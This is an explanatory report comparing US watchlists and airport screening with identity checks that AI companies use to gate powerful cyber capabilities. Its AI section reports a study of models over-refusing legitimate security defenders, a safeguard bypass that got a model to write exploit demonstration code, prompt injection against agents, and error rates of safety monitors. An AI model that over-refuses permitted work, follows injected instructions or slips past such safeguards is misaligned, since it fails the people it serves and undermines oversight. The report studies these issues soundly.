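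CBP denies revoking anyone's Global Entry membership for exercising free speech. It says it may revoke membership because of a crime, a customs or immigration violation, or a failure to show that the traveller is low-risk, and that people can ask for a review and still fly without Global Entry. Being able to fly without it probably won't defeat the lawsuit, because the Supreme Court has long held that the government may not withdraw even an optional benefit to punish protected speech. It is harder to establish why each person lost their membership. The timing is suspicious, but among thousands of observers, a few would lose their membership for unrelated reasons. The phrase "inability to demonstrate low-risk traveler status" is too vague to show whether these revocations were retaliation.

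A separate lawsuit seeks records about an alleged database of protesters. The Intercept (2026), a news site, sued the Department of Homeland Security in June after the department acknowledged its requests but produced no documents. The site cites a video in which an agent tells a woman that he is recording her for "a nice little database" and that she is now considered a domestic terrorist. The agent may have been describing a real database or trying to frighten her. The department has denied running a database of domestic terrorists.

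The most detailed evidence comes from a case in Maine. Government lawyers told the court that a few officers had violated departmental policy by making empty threats. The judge refused an emergency order because he couldn't tell whether the agents were following a policy or acting on their own. The plaintiffs then obtained some internal records and testimony, which they describe in *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in October.

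The plaintiffs say that an agent phoned one of them, Carlyn Williams, to warn that she could be put on a domestic terrorism watchlist. They say he also created a record about her in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of it. According to the plaintiffs, a department witness testified that threatening observers with such a designation could be an appropriate technique. This is one side's summary of the evidence, and an investigative record is not a place on the terrorist watchlist. But if the account is right, the record had much the same effect at the border.

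Common Cause, a group that campaigns on democracy and government accountability, filed a wider challenge to the surveillance of observers in September, according to NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026).

### Should people on the list be able to buy guns?

Federal law doesn't stop someone from buying a gun just because he is on the watchlist. GAO counted 2,233 background checks on listed people who wanted guns or explosives between 2004 and 2014, and 91% of the purchases went ahead. After the Orlando nightclub shooting in June 2016, senators proposed several ways to change this.

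| Proposal | When officials could block a sale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dianne Feinstein, Democrat | If they reasonably suspected the buyer of involvement in terrorism | Failed, 47–53 |
| John Cornyn, Republican | For about three days, then only if a judge found probable cause | Won 53–47, short of the 60 votes it needed |
| Susan Collins, Republican | If the buyer was on the No Fly or Selectee List, with a right to appeal afterwards | Survived a vote to kill it, 52–46, but never passed |

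The ACLU and the National Rifle Association (NRA) both objected to letting officials deny someone a gun because of a secret list. The ACLU had argued in court for six years that the No Fly List was unreliable and unfair, and using it to deny people guns would have made its mistakes more harmful. The NRA thought officials shouldn't be able to take away a constitutional right on suspicion, and it supported Cornyn's version, which required a judge's approval.

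Supporters could reply that a man considered too dangerous to board a plane should not be allowed to buy a rifle. That argument is strong if the listing is sound, though a refusal at a gun shop might tell a suspect that he was under investigation. A ban on gun sales to people currently listed would not have stopped the Orlando gunman, because officials had taken him off the watchlist before he bought his weapons.

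### Who bears the burden?

Most people on the list are foreigners, but Muslim, Arab and South Asian Americans have long said that officials single them out. Some Muslims have alleged that FBI agents used the list to pressure them to become informants.

Outsiders rarely see the names on the No Fly List, but in January 2023 a Swiss hacker, maia arson crimew, found a copy on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline. CommuteAir confirmed that the copy was from 2019. It had more than 1.5 million entries, and CAIR estimated that about 98% of the names were Muslim.

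That figure describes entries, not people, and the file included aliases and alternative spellings. In 2016 the FBI told Feinstein that about 81,000 people were on the No Fly List. If the number was similar in 2019, each person had about 18 entries on average. Arabic names can be spelled in many ways in English, which inflates their share of the entries. If 80 of 100 listed people had Muslim names with 20 spellings each, and the other 20 people had three spellings each, Muslim names would make up 96% of the entries (1,600 of 1,660) but belong to 80% of the people.

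A name is also an imperfect guide to religion. And if officials were mainly looking for members of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, even a fair list would contain mostly Muslims. To show discrimination, the analysis would have to compare the evidence for each listing and find that officials listed Muslims on weaker evidence than other people. It can't do this because the file doesn't include the reasons for listing anyone.

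Even after allowing for extra spellings, most of the people listed were very probably Muslim, so most of those listed wrongly probably were too. Misidentification also affects some people more than others. Every listed Mohamed Ali creates possible matches with thousands of innocent namesakes, while someone called Peter Novak will rarely be mistaken for someone on the list.

### Why new uses come easily

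Secure Flight took years to build, but once it was running, the government received almost every air passenger's name and birth date. Comparing them with another set of records required little more than those records and some computing time. TSA reportedly began helping ICE two months before the agencies signed their agreement.

Reusing data can avoid the wasted expense of building a separate system for every purpose, but the original safeguards don't automatically apply to new uses. DHS TRIP can correct TSA's record of a traveller, but ICE has to fix mistakes in its own files. The courts' decisions about the No Fly List also depended on the danger of an attack, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy when officials are looking for someone who overstayed a visa.

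Who has to approve a new use largely determines whether anyone debates it in public. Feinstein, Cornyn and Collins needed a new law, so the Senate debated their proposals and voted. An Attorney General's order was enough to add organised crime to the Screening Center's work, and TSA and ICE relied on a rule that was already 17 years old. A lawsuit by American Oversight made their agreement public 14 months after they signed it.

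## Which AI models already check who the user is?

Most people can still use ChatGPT or Claude without showing identification. The developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly ask for it when someone wants a capability that could do serious damage, especially in cybersecurity. People apply for access and get it if they qualify, much like with PreCheck. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to refuse a category of people, and the company had no quick way to tell who was in that category.

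### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI started its identity checks with developers who build products on its models. In April 2025, it began asking them for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models, and accepted each ID for only one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in Business Standard. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests other likely motives, such as keeping out developers from certain countries and protecting the models from theft. The limit on reusing an ID serves all these aims, because a banned developer can't immediately open another account with the same passport. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, let each person verify only one account or organisation.

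In February 2026 OpenAI started a trusted access program for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company's safeguards were blocking legitimate users because defenders and criminals can make the same requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company was focusing less on restricting what models could do and more on verifying who used them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

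The program is now called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI stops dangerous requests mainly by using filters outside the model to screen what users ask, and by training the model to refuse some tasks. Blue relaxes the filters on certain models for approved defenders. Red also gives approved organisations specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

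Whether a user can get help with advanced requests, such as writing code that combines several security flaws into one attack, depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI approves them for Red access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with such requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

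Only organisations can apply for Red. An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, register a physical security key and pass an identity check, and OpenAI may still reject the application. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check goes through a company called Persona and also uses signals such as the condition of the user's device.

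A criminal with a stolen password could get into an approved researcher's account, just as a listed man could travel on someone else's passport. Because OpenAI requires the security key, the criminal would have to steal a physical object as well. But the key doesn't show who is holding it, so a researcher could break the rules and lend it to a friend. OpenAI also knows less about people who get access through an employer, because it approves the organisation and lets administrators there choose the users.

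### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, also through Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to pass one to access certain capabilities or as part of routine account checks. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet its legal obligations.

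Anthropic at first chose the users of its strongest models itself. That spring it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, so it let only a handful of organisations use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By June the group had grown to about 150 organisations, including NATO and Samsung, in 15 countries, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the full list.

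On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to a weaker model, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a user's identity determined what they could do with it.

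People can now apply for access to Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals and organisations, and covers work such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. They can have up to 75 users and must supply evidence such as professional certificates or a recent test report.
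- **Specialized Access** is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and flight software. They can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Approval applies only to cybersecurity, so a virologist who joined the program would face the same limits on biology as anyone else. Customers who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services have to apply to Anthropic too.

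The table sets out the five parts of each company's security program.

| Part of the gate | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Government ID for individuals; a separate check for organisations | Government ID and possibly a selfie; organisations also give registration details |
| List | Approved people and organisations | Approved people and organisations |
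| Matching rule | The user signs in to an approved account | The user signs in to an approved account |
| Decision | Standard safeguards, Blue or Red | Standard safeguards or one of three tiers |
| Correcting errors | Some applicants can try again | Applicants can reapply after seven days |

Matching is much simpler here than in Secure Flight. TSA has to decide whether a passenger named Alexey Volkov is the Alexey Volkov on its list, because the listed man never agreed to help it recognise him. An approved AI user wants the company to recognise him, so he registers an account and signs in. The harder comparison comes when he applies, and the company checks his face against his ID or the name on his certificates against his application.

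### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The order required Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. Kahn (2026) reported that night that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

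The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

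Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The ID checks it had introduced in April covered only some users, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. When a business connects Claude to its own software, Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee is using it. Even a passport might not have been enough, because US export rules normally treat a permanent resident with a foreign passport much like a citizen.

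A rule against foreigners therefore shut out Americans too, including people who used the models to protect American systems. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic argued that the danger was small. When it tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Those models included China's Kimi K2.7, so blocking Fable 5 would not have kept that ability from the Chinese military. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence about the next bypass, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, and officials could reasonably worry that a user who got past the safeguards once might later reach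 Mythos 5's much more dangerous abilities.

Even if that worry was justified, nationality was a crude test. Very few foreigners work for a hostile intelligence service, and those who do can use a stolen American account. But officials who feared an immediate threat may have had no better test, since they could not name every agent who might try to use the models.

The two sides negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, reserving the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The partners included more than 100 US institutions. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Within two weeks, the government had moved from banning a category of people to approving a list of organisations.

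The same day, another AI developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it did so at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. The developer described the limited release as a short-term step.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s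 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Why lawyers called the order new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This lets the department act quickly, without first publishing a rule for a whole industry. For example, a letter might tell a chip equipment maker that it needs permission to keep supplying a particular Chinese customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters usually concern specific customers and often come before broader public restrictions.

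Anthropic's letter required licences rather than banning anyone outright. It covered people inside the United States because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. Employers in sensitive industries have long had to follow this rule, but they usually know who their employees are, while an AI company may have millions of customers it has never met.

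Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain an item.

Lawyers doubted that these powers covered what he had done. The government had previously proposed controls on a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. According to Mayer Brown, this was apparently the first time the government had treated the model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers back. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export.

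The order's breadth was also new. The regulation about military intelligence covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers from this that the department did not yet have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The firm accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

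Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether the department had followed the steps the 2018 act requires before controlling an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

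Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

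### Is there a No Fly List for AI?

There is no publicly known government list of people barred from using AI models, or list of banned users that AI companies share. Each company closes accounts under its own rules. The closest thing to a list of barred users is the US Treasury's sanctions list, which names people and organisations that American companies, including AI companies, generally may not do business with. The Treasury did not create it to control who uses AI.

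Most of the existing AI checks use approved lists, while the June order used a refused category.

| Scheme | What it resembles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer checks | Approved list | OpenAI |
| Daybreak | Approved list; excludes under-18s and some regions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's early releases of Mythos | Approved list, by invitation | Anthropic |
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved list | Anthropic, working with the government on the highest tier |
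| Order of 12 June | Refused category: foreign nationals | Commerce Department |
| Exemption of 26 June | Approved list | Commerce Department |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to handle identity documents, which would make a shared list of refused users easier to build, though it doesn't mean anyone is building one. Anthropic says its contracts let partners like Persona use the data only for identity checks and fraud prevention. How much protection this gives depends partly on what counts as fraud prevention, which could arguably include recognising a person whom another customer has banned.

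The closest proposal to a government list is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026. It concerns distillation, in which a company sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. According to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, it would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and let the government impose sanctions and export restrictions on those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 that month (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). In August a bipartisan group of senators introduced the BLADE Act, which has a similar aim (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026).

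Unlike the No Fly List, Huizenga's list would be public, so a Chinese AI company could see that it was listed. It would be used to punish copying that officials believe has already happened, while the No Fly List is based on officials' predictions of violence. A listed company could open accounts under other names, so to enforce the list, American developers would probably have to check the identities of more customers, including people with no connection to China.

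Other bills would require checks on users directly. The GUARD Act would make people create accounts and verify their age before using AI chatbots, and would ban minors from AI "companions", according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026 (U.S. Senate (2025)). A chatbot company can verify that someone is an adult without knowing their name, but if it relies on government IDs, it may learn their name too. The GUARD Act would probably affect more people than the other proposals, because it covers ordinary conversation as well as hacking tools.

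The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 and went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips over the internet. FDD Action (2026) argues that stopping them will require cloud providers to identify their customers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill could also affect how the Commerce Department interprets its powers over AI models. If it did, another order like the one in June would have a stronger legal basis.

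### Who sets the criteria?

OpenAI says it wants to get powerful tools to defenders before attackers have them. This is a good reason to vet people, since the alternatives are to give everyone the tools or to withhold them from defenders too. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different access. But its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that nobody has made clear who sets the access tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for people who are refused.

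Anthropic now answers part of this objection. A small security testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, has two certified testers and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm founded six months ago can see that it probably has to wait. But meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic publishes much less about how it and the government judge applications for Specialized Access.

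OpenAI uses vaguer criteria. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known security company could easily argue that it meets the last criterion, but a freelancer who quietly fixes hospital software might not know how to. Some vagueness may be useful, since a criminal could tailor an application to published rules. That is a weaker reason for hiding requirements that are hard to fake, such as a certificate OpenAI can check with its issuer.

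RUSI is more critical of the government. On 2 June, ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show officials their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Developers could then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A classified threshold determines which models this covers, so outsiders can't tell when the process should apply. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where a published law sets out the AI Office's powers to examine models.

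The Commerce Department could make its rules clearer without revealing much to an attacker. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that the same criteria apply to every developer and each one can prepare. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on the release of powerful models, but doubted that more regulation would improve national security. He also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. That process is officially voluntary, but a developer that saw Anthropic's models go offline may hesitate to refuse.

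## What mistakes would an identity check for AI models make?

An identity check for AI models can fail in the same ways as an airport check. It can turn away people who can't prove who they are, confuse one user with another, or stop a correctly identified user whom the company has wrongly judged dangerous. It can also miss dangerous users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing checks provide some evidence about these errors, though more about the people they stopped than about those they missed.

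### People who can't prove who they are

Anthropic accepts only a physical, undamaged and unexpired government photo ID. It refuses digital driving licences and temporary paper ones, so someone who has just lost a wallet may have nothing to show. TSA, by contrast, will try to identify a traveller who has no acceptable document. Anthropic gives users several attempts, then directs them to a help form.

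Software can also fail to read a valid document. A developer who posted *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026) on OpenAI's forum said that a language mismatch had locked the verification process. The system did not allow a second try, so the developer could use OpenAI's older models but not some of its advanced ones.

Face checks are a particular problem for people who can't see the screen. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused his Claude account in May because it suspected he was a child. To get back in, he could let software estimate his age from his face or show identification. The software never recognised his face, and he was still waiting for an ID. In November he reported that he had regained access with a state ID and a different verification app. He had just enough sight to line up his phone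 with a code on another screen, which someone with no sight might not have managed. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common the problem is.

People can also lose access after passing a check. On 19 August 2026, users of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's program for vetted security work, found that their access had disappeared. OpenAI said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and told people to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI did not make clear whether the fault had cancelled valid approvals or let in people who should not have passed.

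Some users got stuck when they reapplied. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one wrote that after more than a month of access, he followed OpenAI's instructions and was then found ineligible. Support staff told him they couldn't restore his earlier result. Another said the system locked him out after three failed attempts. People whose second check went smoothly had little reason to post, so we can't tell from the thread what share of users had trouble. But it shows that a company's mistake can leave the user having to prove his case again, much as Rahinah Ibrahim had to after an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly.

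### One account, several users

Passport and face checks should mix up people with similar names much less often than airport checks did, but some proposals would reintroduce the problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that cloud companies identify customers who want enough computing power to train the most advanced models and check them against global watchlists. A company that did this would have to decide how similar a customer's name must be to a listed name to count as a match, as TSA does.

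The more common problem is that an account doesn't show who is using it. A family may share a subscription. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for defensive security work covers every user, so an accountant gets it along with the security staff. Larger customers can limit access to particular roles or workspaces. OpenAI approves companies on the condition that only their own personnel use the program, and only for permitted work.

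Suspicion can spread through an account in the same way. According to OpenAI, many risky-looking requests can trigger temporary extra checks on everything the account does, including requests unrelated to security or biology. If two people share the account, one person's malware research can trigger checks that slow down the other's requests for help with an essay. OpenAI also has safeguards that respond when suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic passes a threshold.

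Software agents make it even harder to say who the user is. An agent may send thousands of requests under its owner's account while the owner is asleep. It can also come across a web page with hidden instructions to do something harmful, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the company will have correctly identified the account holder but not the person who wrote the instructions. Agents have become much better at resisting this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in one set of tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But at that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such attacks would still follow the hidden instructions in about two of them.

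### When ordinary work looks like an attack

The AI counterpart of a wrongful listing is a flag placed on the intended account for a mistaken reason. Security work produces many such flags. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who has stolen the code. Anthropic says that for riskier kinds of security work, the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

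*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused legitimate defenders. The 2,390 requests it analysed came from a competition in which student teams protect computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Requests to analyse malware or secure systems had some of the highest refusal rates, while the models refused no requests to analyse logs.

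The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed those claims from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have made refusal more likely. Part of the original gap could have arisen because students mentioned authorisation when asking for riskier things. The models' suspicion is understandable, since anyone can type "I'm on the blue team" and attackers often do. A verified identity would be much better evidence than a sentence in the request.

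All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But more recent safeguards still stop harmless work, sometimes deliberately. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5 to block many requests it knew were probably benign so they would miss fewer dangerous ones. TSA makes a similar choice when it decides how closely a passenger's details must match a watchlist entry.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives error figures for one such monitor. Security experts labelled a set of difficult examples, and OpenAI tested whether the monitor could pick out the high-risk ones.

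| What the monitor read | High-risk examples it caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63 of every 100 requests the monitor flagged were not high-risk, and it missed more than a fifth of the high-risk ones. OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. The company says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

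A single false alarm may block only one answer, but OpenAI also keeps a running record of risk for each account, with strikes and expert review. Legitimate specialists are the most likely to build up false flags on that record. If each harmless security request has a 1% chance of a false flag, someone who makes two such requests a month will probably never notice, while a professional who makes 200 has an 87% chance of at least one flag that month, assuming the errors are independent.

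OpenAI says a warning does not by itself mean it has found a violation, but a warning can still affect how the company treats the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This treatment resembles the Selectee List more than the No Fly List, because the user keeps access to the service but faces more restrictions.

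### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. It reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The number jumped to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, the latest period reported (Anthropic, 2026).

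| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

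Neither percentage is an error rate. The share of appeals that succeeded covers only people who appealed, and they may have had better cases than those who didn't. Using the share of bans reversed as an error rate would mean assuming that every ban nobody appealed was correct, along with every ban Anthropic upheld.

An invented example shows how far off the second percentage could be. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them by mistake. If 10% of the wrongly banned people appeal and reviewers recognise the mistake in one case out of five, there are 500 appeals and 100 reversals. If 3% of the rightly banned people also appeal, all without success, they add 2,850 appeals. The company would then report that 3% of appeals succeeded and that it reversed 0.1% of bans. Those figures are close to Anthropic's for late 2025, yet the true error rate is 5%. The company would report the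 same totals if it had made only 100 mistakes and all 100 people had appealed and won.

Anthropic also bans accounts for very different reasons, including repeated misuse, breaches of its terms of service, and being created in a country where it doesn't offer Claude. A student in an unsupported country may have broken the rules without being dangerous to anyone. One person can also open many accounts, so the 11.4 million banned accounts may belong to fewer people.

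The latest increase is hard to interpret for the same reasons. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. If the reversals were justified, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, which is a large number.

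### A billion users and a thousand dangerous ones

Dangerous users are probably so rare that even an accurate check of everyone would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A check catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 people correctly and about a million by mistake:

900 ÷ (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%

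Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people the check flags would be dangerous. The inputs to this estimate are invented, but Secure Flight has the same problem because listed passengers are rare. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut its false-flag rate from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

A larger share of the check's flags would be correct if the company checked only a group in which dangerous users were more common. Suppose it checks only users who want help writing code that exploits software flaws. There are 100,000 of them, including 500 of the dangerous users. With the same accuracy as before, the check would flag 450 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. The share is higher because one in 200 of the people checked is dangerous, instead of one in a million.

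That result is too optimistic, because harmless people who want to write exploits look much more like attackers than the average user does. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of them, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

| Group checked | False-flag rate | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion users | 0.1% | 900 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
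| 100,000 who want help with exploits | 0.1% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
| The same 100,000 | 5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |

Even in the last row, the narrow check flags about 200 times fewer harmless people than the check of everyone, and those it flags lose one capability instead of the whole service. But it never examines the other 500 dangerous users. How much that matters depends on what they can do with the ordinary model. If that model can help them cause serious harm in some other way, the company has chosen the wrong capability to restrict.

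### The people a check would miss

A passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. A criminal with a genuine passport, a clean record and a job at a security firm could pass every check described so far. The No Fly List likewise can't stop an attacker whom no agency has nominated for it.

People can also use somebody else's approval. The risks OpenAI plans for include stolen trusted accounts and approved users who go beyond the work they have permission to do. It also considers people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, which a company could miss if it looked at each account separately.

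Open-weight models limit what any of these checks can achieve. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't ask for identification or see how it is used. Users can also retrain it to refuse less. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap for cybersecurity in October. OpenAI has pointed out that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

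A dangerous user whom OpenAI and Anthropic both turn away may therefore have to wait only a few months for a similar capability, whereas a ban from US flights covers every airline and can last for years. The delay still helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first. It helps most with software that updates itself within days, and much less with hospital equipment that may run for years without an update.

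If delay is the main benefit, companies should relax a restriction once anyone can download a model that does the same thing. Otherwise the check will keep burdening legitimate users after it has stopped delaying attackers. Anthropic already applies part of this idea to Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but is more willing to let it find vulnerabilities that those models can also find.

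### Watching use and refusing one capability

An AI company has two advantages over an airport. First, it can watch what people do with its model. TSA has to decide whether to let a passenger board before he has done anything on the plane, while an AI company can let a user in and still stop a particular answer. OpenAI monitors patterns inside GPT-6 Astra as it writes. If they suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to continue.

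Monitoring makes it less important to predict correctly who is dangerous, but it requires the company to examine people's work, some of it confidential. Anthropic generally requires members of its security program to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Monitoring also makes mistakes, as the error figures for OpenAI's monitor show. It works best alongside an identity check, because knowing that a request comes from an approved tester at a power company can help explain why it looks like an attack.

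The second advantage is that the company can refuse one request and allow everything else. A student whose harmless question triggers Fable 5's biology filter may still get a useful answer from Anthropic's weaker fallback model. Someone on the No Fly List has no similar alternative.

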